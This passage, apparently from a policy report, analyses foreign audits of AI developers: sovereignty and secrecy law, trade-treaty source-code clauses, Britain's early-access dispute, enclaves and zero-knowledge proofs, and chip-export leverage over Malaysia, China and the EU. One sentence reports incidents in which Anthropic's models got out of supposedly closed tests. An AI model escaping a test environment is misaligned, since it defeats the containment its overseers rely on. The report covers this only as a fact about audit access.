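A small country may also struggle to enforce a ruling it has won. After the US failed to comply in the betting case, Antigua asked for permission to withhold benefits worth $3.4 billion a year. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to withhold $21 million a year by suspending protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. The US never changed its laws to let Antigua's betting sites in, and instead moved to withdraw its promise on gambling services. GATS permits a country to withdraw a promise if it gives at least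 three months' notice and negotiates compensation with the members affected. A government that wanted to restrict foreign AI could try the same with its promises on computer services, but the most-favoured-nation rule would still apply.

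## Will governments and developers let foreign auditors in?

A government can demand an audit before it admits a model to its market, but it can't send auditors into another country without that country's permission. The developer must also agree, if only to keep its access to the market. Leading American developers have let British officials test many of their models. But in September 2026, news broke that the White House had asked the companies to withhold new models from Britain.

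### Whose permission?

In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Lotus* case that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law allows it. French officials therefore can't search a developer's office in San Francisco, even if the developer has broken French law. They need the US government's consent, either in a treaty or for the particular visit.

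A company's invitation may not be enough to make a foreign audit legal. Under Article 271 of the Swiss criminal code, a person who does a foreign authority's official work in Switzerland without government permission can go to prison for up to three years. If a Zurich laboratory invited Japanese regulators to question its engineers, the regulators could face prosecution.

Governments can avoid some of these obstacles by collecting evidence from home. The European Commission can write to a developer abroad for documents, and any regulator can test an online model from its own office. A government can also penalize refusal. American inspectors can't force their way into an Indian drug factory, but since 2012 US law has treated a drug as adulterated if its factory refuses an inspection. India presumably tolerates the visits because its manufacturers want American customers. An AI developer could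 accept audits for the same reason, if its own government let it choose.

### What the auditors would see

Auditors can do a lot without access to the model's weights, but almost everything they might ask for would also interest a competitor or a spy.

| Auditors ask for | To find out | What they could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the company has safety rules and follows them | Product plans and weaknesses nobody has fixed |
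| Interviews | What staff actually do | Research ideas, and which engineers a rival should hire |
| The online service | How the model treats a customer | Little, unless the developer turns off the safeguards |
| Internal logs | What models did, and whether anyone noticed | Users' conversations and the workings of the monitoring system |
| Model weights | How the model works inside, and how it behaves after retraining | The whole model, if somebody copies the file |
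| Data-centre records | Which chips did what, and for whom | Customers' identities and the timing of the next model |

An ordinary customer's account is often too limited for a serious test. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published results on 1 December 2026 for OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra broke into the research section of a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A regulator with a customer's account would probably have measured the safeguards rather than the models' hacking ability. The institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to test the models without safeguards, but not necessarily a copy of the weights.

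Developers have sometimes shown friendly governments much more. According to CyberScoop, they have given American and British government researchers access to models, classifiers and training data. The UK AI Security Institute says its collaborations also give it privileged access to companies' development approaches, which a rival would want to learn.

Logs seem harder for auditors to get. After three incidents in which Anthropic's models got out of supposedly closed tests, the company said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar (2026), an American congressman, replied that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while the company withheld the logs. A foreign regulator could threaten to shut a company out of its market, which Casar can't do alone, but the logs it requested might include records of other countries' citizens.

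### China's secrecy laws

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) requires official approval before anyone in China gives data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body. An earlier draft covered only data that a foreign authority had requested. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, explains that the final version also covers data a company hands over voluntarily.

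The authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 36 up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million (roughly $700,000) if the consequences are serious. A large developer could easily pay that. But in serious cases the authorities can also revoke its business licence, and they can fine the responsible employees.

The article would probably cover a demand from the European Commission for logs on a server in Shanghai, because the Commission can fine developers. It less clearly covers a request from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but is not a law enforcement agency. A private auditor isn't one either, but a developer could hardly rely on that if it used the auditor to pass logs to a foreign regulator. Questions typed into a public chatbot and tests on weights that anyone can download should fall outside the article. Logs on a server in Singapore should too, although other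 Chinese rules on exporting data might have applied when the developer moved them there.

State secrets are a separate problem, which Article 53 of the same law leaves to China's state-secrets law. That law can cover scientific and technological matters, and giving a state secret to a foreigner is a crime. A developer may not know whether officials would classify its training methods, so it is safest to ask the officials first.

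Decree 834, one of two that China added in April 2026, restricts foreign organisations' investigations of industrial and supply chains inside China. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) advises companies to consider pausing or adjusting their supply-chain audits there. Auditors would run a similar risk if they traced AI chips from one Chinese supplier to the next, but testing a finished model would be safer.

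Decree 835 lets the authorities forbid companies to comply with foreign measures that China considers improper. One factor in that judgment, in Sinocism (2026)'s translation, is whether the conduct has an appropriate connection to the foreign country. France would have an obvious connection to a model on sale in Paris but hardly any to an unreleased model in Hangzhou. According to Morgan Lewis, the decree had no detailed guidelines when it took effect, so a developer would have to ask the authorities whether it could comply with a foreign audit requirement.

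But China can choose to approve an audit. Under Article 36, the authorities handle foreign requests according to treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. American inspectors got access to Chinese accounting firms' files in 2022 through an agreement between regulators.

### What American auditors' counterparts can't see

The US has no general equivalent of Article 36, but export controls can have a similar effect. If an American company shows controlled technical information to a foreigner, the law treats this as an export, even if it happens in the US. Published information is exempt, and an auditor could usually discuss a company's safety policies without a licence. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models.

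Even without that rule, the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models applied to British auditors as it did to other foreigners. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. A foreign regulator could therefore plan a test under the published rules and lose access the same day.

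Classification also hides the American government's own tests. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details of the government's framework for evaluating advanced models, which left allies unsure what it contained. A foreign auditor could examine the same model without knowing whether the Americans had already found the flaw it was looking for. The US can share classified results with a close ally such as Britain, but Brazil would be much less likely to see them.

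### Trade secrets and source code

Trade-secret law is a fairly weak obstacle to foreign audits. It protects valuable information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and showing the information to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally end that protection. A leak would be harder to remedy. The developer would have to prove, perhaps in the foreign country's own courts, that one of its officials told a rival about the developer's training method, and the rival would still know the method even if the developer won.

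Some trade agreements restrict demands for source code, the instructions that programmers write. Article 19.16 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) forbids a member to demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition for selling or using another member's software. Article 14.17 of the Trans-Pacific Partnership has a similar rule but doesn't mention algorithms. Its text, which Knowledge Ecology International reproduces, covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The US left that partnership, but the successor agreement kept the rule because members didn't suspend it. Global Affairs Canada's *How to read the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP)* explains that the successor kept every provision that members didn't expressly suspend.

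| A government demands | USMCA | CPTPP |
|---|---|---|
| Source code from every developer before sale | Forbidden | Forbidden for mass-market software |
| Source code for a specific inspection of one developer | Allowed, with safeguards against leaks | No express exception for regulators, so the government would need one of the treaty's general exceptions |
| Model weights | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
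| Tests, documents, logs or interviews | Allowed, if the demand doesn't include source code | Allowed, on the same condition |
| Source code before it will export chips | Apparently allowed | Apparently allowed |

The clauses limit conditions on the sale or use of software in the importing country, so they don't seem to restrict what a government asks of a foreign chip buyer. They also protect only developers from other member countries, so neither agreement would help a Chinese developer.

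The campaign group Public Citizen objects in its *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) that the USMCA exception lets regulators get the code only for a specific investigation, so they may have to wait until the software has hurt someone. This is a fair concern, but the USMCA article also mentions inspections and examinations, which needn't follow an accident. It is unclear whether a yearly audit of every developer would count as a "specific" inspection.

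It is also unclear how the agreement treats model weights. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* describes an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem or getting a result. Weights are numbers in a separate file, and nobody writes them as source code, but a developer could argue that they serve the same function as source code in ordinary software. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible change to the agreement, not a confirmed proposal.

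These clauses would inconvenience AI auditors less than auditors of ordinary software, because training code shows how a developer made a model but little about what the model learned.

### How Britain lost early access and got it back

Britain had good reason to expect continued access. The UK AI Security Institute says that it and its American counterpart agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. CEPA reports that when Anthropic judged its first Mythos model too dangerous for general release in 2026, the British institute was the only non-American body allowed to assess the model's safety.

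On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners but did not give it to the British institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, saying that no organisation outside the US had the model. He added that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until the US government had tested them. An unnamed official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first and had this policy "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story ran in Business Standard as *Donald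 Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic seems to have complied, though it hasn't publicly given the request as its reason for withholding Mythos 5.1.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test leading models before release after all. He credited a recent summit, attended by King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a journalist asked whether the deal would last, he said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

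The American request had a sensible purpose, since a government should repair its networks quickly when a model can break into them. But the US needed no new law to interrupt the testing, and Britain had no legal right to insist on it. A delay of a few weeks can defeat the purpose of a pre-release test. A South Korean official told MLex that American influence over how companies release models such as Mythos had made the leading national AI institutes uneasy. If Britain had to lobby for its access, countries with weaker ties to Washington should probably expect less access.

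### Neutral inspectors, reading rooms and observers

A government might admit inspectors from an international body more readily than officials from a rival country. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites in countries that would not admit each other's inspectors. But the host country has a say in who comes. In September 2023, Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors, and the agency could only protest.

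Neutral inspectors can also spy. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. An AI inspectorate could search its staff and forbid them to carry devices, but an expert who understood a new training method could still remember it and pass it on.

Another option is a supervised reading room, where auditors examine files on the developer's computers and leave without copies. The Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened a similar centre in Banbury, England, in 2010, where security-cleared staff examined its telecoms equipment and source code. Huawei paid for the centre, and British intelligence officials later helped oversee it. In 2018 its oversight board said the centre could provide only limited assurance. One difficulty was proving that the code the staff had read was the code running in British networks.

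The centre found real weaknesses, so Huawei hadn't simply bought a good report. But the inspections didn't protect Huawei's market in Britain, which banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment in 2020, after American sanctions had cut the company off from the chips it used. AI auditors would have the same difficulty confirming that the model they examined is the one the developer sells. They would also need computers in the room to run the model, because nobody can judge it by reading billions of numbers.

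The home regulator could instead carry out the audit while foreign observers watch. This avoids most of the sovereignty problem, and the regulator can keep the most sensitive papers to itself. The observers should choose at least some of the tests and records, or they'll see only what their hosts want them to see.

The arrangement also depends on a capable home regulator, because foreign observers can't watch an audit that the regulator has no power to carry out. The Next Web points out that the American government's voluntary tests have no legal basis. In China, many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to the most advanced models or their logs, as Lee and Hedlin write in Delo.

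### Checking a claim without seeing the model

A developer could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to prove some facts about a model while keeping its weights secret. The developer first publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights. The auditor then sends a question, and the developer returns the answer with a mathematical proof that those weights produced it. The proof fails if the developer secretly uses a safer model for the test.

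The proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo published zkLLM, a system that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 1,000 answers would take more than ten days on one machine, and frontier models are probably far larger. The proof also shows only that the committed model gave the answer, so somebody still has to check that the developer sells that model.

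A faster option is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that hides data even from the computer's owner and produces a signed record of which program it ran. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the questions, and only the score comes out. The auditor's questions stay secret too, which matters if they concern biological weapons. OpenMined, a non-profit, has tried this with Anthropic and the British institute, but the pilot used a small public model and public questions, so neither side risked exposing a real secret.

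The developer may own the computer that contains the enclave, which is a serious weakness. In October 2025, American researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys from several current enclaves. A dishonest developer could use those keys to forge the signed record. The auditor could put the machine in a guarded room, but a Chinese developer might still be unwilling to trust its weights to an American chip.

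Auditors could also check a developer's account of how it trained a model. The developer would save the weights at regular intervals, and the auditor would rerun randomly chosen segments of the training inside the developer's building. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor reruns *k* of them, then:

chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tested related methods in 2023 on small language models such as GPT-2, and caught every cheating technique known from earlier work. A frontier model would be harder to check, partly because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest rerun may not match exactly.

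This check works only on training that the developer has declared. If the developer trained a second model on undeclared chips, every segment in its records could still be true. The auditor would need data-centre records to account for those chips, and would have to ask the host government for permission to see them.

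## Would access conditions change behaviour or provoke retaliation?

Small countries that depend on American chips would probably accept an audit to keep getting them. When the US tightened its chip rules in November 2026, Malaysia promised to comply within days, and Singapore offered to help American officials check companies there. China, which makes its own chips and controls minerals that American factories need, threatened countermeasures.

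### When does a government give in?

In a simple model, a government accepts a foreign audit if:

chance of losing access × value of access > cost of complying + political cost of yielding

The political cost is how much ministers would give up to avoid looking weak at home. Nobody can measure it, but a model that omits it would overstate how willing governments are to comply.

Suppose that data centres in country B, the home of the imaginary developer Tessel, earn €2 billion a year using imported chips. B's ministers think that if they refuse an audit, there is a 60% chance that the supplier will cut B off, so the expected loss from refusing is €1.2 billion. Accepting would cost B €300 million in inspectors and lost customers, and the ministers count the embarrassment as a further €400 million loss. B accepts the audit because the total of €700 million is less than €1.2 billion.

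Then another supplier offers slower chips that would preserve 70% of those earnings. The expected loss falls to €360 million, so B refuses. B would refuse as long as the new chips preserved more than about 42% of the earnings.

| Situation | Expected loss B avoids by accepting | Cost of accepting | B's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other supplier | €1.2 billion | €700 million | Accepts |
| Another supplier can replace 70% of the earnings | €360 million | €700 million | Refuses |
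| No other supplier, but a 30% chance of losing access even after accepting | €600 million | €700 million | Refuses |
| No other supplier, but B can retaliate, which lowers the chance of a cut-off to 30% | €600 million | €700 million | Refuses |

A country that expects to be cut off whatever it does has little reason to cooperate. This is a practical reason, in addition to fairness, to publish the standard and give countries a reliable way to regain access.

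The supplier can also lower B's cost of accepting the audit. If it paid €200 million towards B's inspectors and halved the embarrassment by letting ministers present the audit as their own reform, accepting would cost B €300 million. B would then accept even with the other supplier available.

### How hard are American chips to replace?

Huawei's Ascend 910C can do about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for Nvidia's H100 and H200. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's 384-chip system outperformed a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips by about two-thirds but used nearly four times the power. It therefore used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of computing, which a country with cheap power might tolerate.

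Getting enough of these chips is harder. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for China. Production has presumably grown since, but Huawei will probably still supply Chinese customers first.

The US discourages other countries from using Huawei's Ascend chips. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using them anywhere could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. That month a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Huawei chips, and her office withdrew the announcement a day later.

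A country that loses access to American models can cope more easily, because it can download an open-weight model instead. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models were about three months behind the best models overall. In September 2026 Trump said America led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but he didn't say what he was measuring.

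A bank in Jakarta that wants a customer-service chatbot loses little by using an open-weight model that is a few months old, though a cyber-defence agency could lose much more. Both need chips to run the model, so open weights weaken a threat to withhold models far more than a threat to withhold chips.

### Why China has bought few H200s

The US has allowed some H200 sales to China since January 2026, but China has not bought many. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He gave no figures, but he attributed the low orders to China's attempt to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

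In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A location check could make smuggling harder, but it could also give Beijing another reason to keep the chips out.

About half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to an industry estimate in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. Chinese companies probably wouldn't rent so much capacity abroad if they could get all they needed at home, so the low orders don't show that they are happy with Chinese chips. The Chinese government seems to value independence from American suppliers more than its companies do.

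If the US threatened to stop H200 sales unless China let auditors inspect its AI developers, China would lose little that it uses. Access to rented chips matters more to Chinese companies, but the US restricted that access in November without asking for audits in return. It could still offer to restore some of it in exchange for audits.

Trump seems to accept that chip controls have limits. He told reporters on 20 November that he wanted China to get only older chips, but that China would make its own if the US sold it none, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

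### How governments reacted to the chip rules

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let ten EU countries import advanced chips freely while limiting the other 17. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, immediately objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. Poland, which was among the 17 and spent a larger share of its national income on defence than any other NATO member, also objected. China's commerce ministry said it would take necessary measures.

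The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule would have let governments raise their limits on chip imports by aligning their export controls with America's, but it included no published criteria for joining the least restricted group of countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule before anyone could see whether countries would reform to get more chips.

The EU later accepted something similar in a trade deal. In a joint statement with the US in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones. The US said it would try to ease exports once those requirements were in place. The statement isn't legally binding and doesn't mention audits, but it links chip supplies to a security standard.

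#### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's behaviour in November 2026 fits the model well. On 10 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had asked for an investigation. Three days later, with new American controls on the way, his ministry said it was checking whether chips had left the country.

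After BIS published the rule, Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements once Washington officially communicated them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). It also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies blacklisted by the US. On 25 November the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*.

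Complying could be expensive. The rule's licence requirement starts at 758 H100s, which use only about one megawatt including servers and cooling, so most large Chinese customers are probably above the limit. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the curbs would take 0.19 percentage points off economic growth in 2027, or roughly 4 billion ringgit (about $1 billion). Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. Investment isn't the same as income, but the difference in size helps explain why Malaysia gave in.

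Singapore had less to lose from stricter domestic checks. It accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue but used only about 1% of the chips, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government knew how chips were used in Singapore's data centres and could help American officials check, but that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls. That limit made the offer easier to defend at home, because Singapore was cooperating without accepting American jurisdiction.

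If the US wants foreign governments to find smuggled chips, it needs to share what it knows about them. Singapore said it had received "limited information or assistance" from the US during its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

#### Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil

Indonesia and Thailand don't appear to have protested publicly. Indonesia had already helped the FBI by searching Megaspeed's office, and Thailand signed a document that same week concluding most of its trade negotiations with the US, so it had a reason to avoid a quarrel.

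Brazil hasn't ruled out negotiating over the rule or contesting it, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo Lula avalia contestar restrições dos EUA à venda de chips*. Brazilian officials weren't especially worried, but they acknowledged that the US had great influence over the supply. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the US for never explaining why Brazil was on the list, and suggests the reason may be a project at the port of Pecém, where TikTok plans a huge data centre. If so, Brazil can't tell whether better customs checks would get it off the list or whether it would have to turn TikTok away.

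A country also gains less from complying if the US may change the terms. After the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he means it, Malaysia could follow every chip rule and still lose American investment.

#### China

China's foreign ministry called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The commerce ministry said China would take countermeasures if the US persisted. In October it had objected just as strongly when the US ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. It had also asked the US to make good use of the two countries' new AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)).

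China has carried out such threats before. In September 2025 the US extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* recounts. The next month China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Within weeks both sides had shelved their measures under a trade truce, so China's retaliation worked at least temporarily.

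China held back at the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, perhaps because it saw Trump as friendlier than the officials around him. But it could easily retaliate by letting the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US lapse. The suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

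The November rule depends on where a company is based, so no Chinese company can escape it by passing an audit. China can only bargain, retaliate or find other chips. Its anger at this rule therefore doesn't show how it would react to a condition it could meet. When the US threatened to delist Chinese companies unless inspectors could read their auditors' files, China eventually let the inspectors in.

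### American pressure on European rules

If the EU banned an American model for failing a test, the US might retaliate too. In August 2025, four days after the joint statement on trade, Trump threatened higher tariffs and restrictions on chip exports for countries with digital taxes or regulations. So if the EU set a condition on access to its market for AI models, the US could use access to chips to pressure it to back down.

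The EU kept enforcing its rules despite the threats. It fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its position in online advertising, and in December it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million for breaking the Digital Services Act. Later that month the US Trade Representative threatened to impose fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral.

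The EU made some concessions. In the joint statement it promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and confirmed that it wouldn't charge big internet companies for using European networks. It also delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules, which suited American companies. But many European companies had asked for the delay and the technical standards were late, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed.

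Canada gave in more openly. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, and two days later Canada cancelled it. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exported goods to the US, while the EU sends about a fifth, so Canada had much more to lose. Both cases fit the model's prediction, though taxes are easier to bargain away than safety rules.

The EU would be in a stronger position to order the withdrawal of a dangerous American model if it had already applied the same test to Mistral. The US could still retaliate, but it would find it harder to persuade other countries that the test was disguised protectionism.

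### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. Trump immediately limited what this could involve, telling reporters he was "not looking to open it up" because the US was ahead. That seems to rule out letting Chinese auditors into American developers, and China is unlikely to admit American ones without getting the same access in return.

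Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could later help an audit scheme, because each country would find it easier to interpret the other's results if both tested for the same dangers in similar ways. But they can exchange methods without sharing any results.

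BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they would create "joint guardrails", but he didn't say what these would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

The official record is much more limited. According to CNA, Chinese readouts quoted Xi as saying the two countries should keep AI under human control. The Straits Times reports that, in the Chinese account, both sides also pledged more cooperation on AI. Neither outlet mentions agreed guardrails in China's account, and the White House had not published its own account when they reported on the summit. On the day of the meeting, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

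Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House included it in its written account of their meeting. The guardrails look more like an intention than an agreement until one of the governments publishes a text.

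The dialogue may also be difficult to arrange. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since the Nvidia scandal. The US Treasury and Commerce departments were fighting over chip policy, and Chinese officials didn't know whom to talk to.

### Are the conditions fair to poorer countries?

Poorer countries can reasonably object that an audit costs them more relative to what they gain. Suppose every country needs 50 inspectors at $100,000 each, or $5 million a year. That is 1% of earnings for a country whose AI and data-centre companies earn $500 million, but 50% for one whose companies earn $10 million.

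They also have little say over the rules. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries took part in all of them, while 118, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, took part in none.

Their best argument may be that powerful countries exempt their own companies and friends. Under the November rule, a Malaysian-owned data centre needs a licence for advanced chips even if it checks its customers more carefully than the exempt American-owned one next door. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* cites Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects the rule to affect firms that rent from American cloud providers less than those that want to own their chips. The rule therefore creates the most obstacles for countries trying to depend less on American companies.

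Supporters of access conditions reply that governments often ignore audits that carry no consequences. Countries' average ICAO score for resolving safety problems, for example, barely rose in ten years. Malaysia, by contrast, went within about two weeks from seeing no reason to investigate Megaspeed's subsidiary to promising compliance. Supporters can also argue that exempting poor countries would give careless developers somewhere to move.

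Malaysia's policy change shows that the US has leverage, but not that using it makes AI safer, since the chip rules include no safety test.

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by studying FATF, which gives priority to countries with larger financial systems. They could compare reforms after bad evaluations in countries just above and just below its size threshold. If those just below reformed as much, publishing an audit might be enough. If they reformed much less, supporters would have a good case for attaching consequences to audit results, though money-laundering controls may be easier to fix than AI oversight.

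The US could also publish how often chips go missing from exempt American companies and from local companies that need a licence. If the rates were similar after allowing for how closely officials had checked each group, the exemption would look like favouritism. Small countries could report what compliance cost them after foreign aid, since a cost they can't afford might be trivial for the country demanding the audit.

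It would also help to know what countries do after they lose access. If Brazil strengthened its controls to get American chips back, the condition would have worked. If its next data centres ran on Huawei chips instead, the US would have lost the sales and its influence over how Brazil used AI chips.
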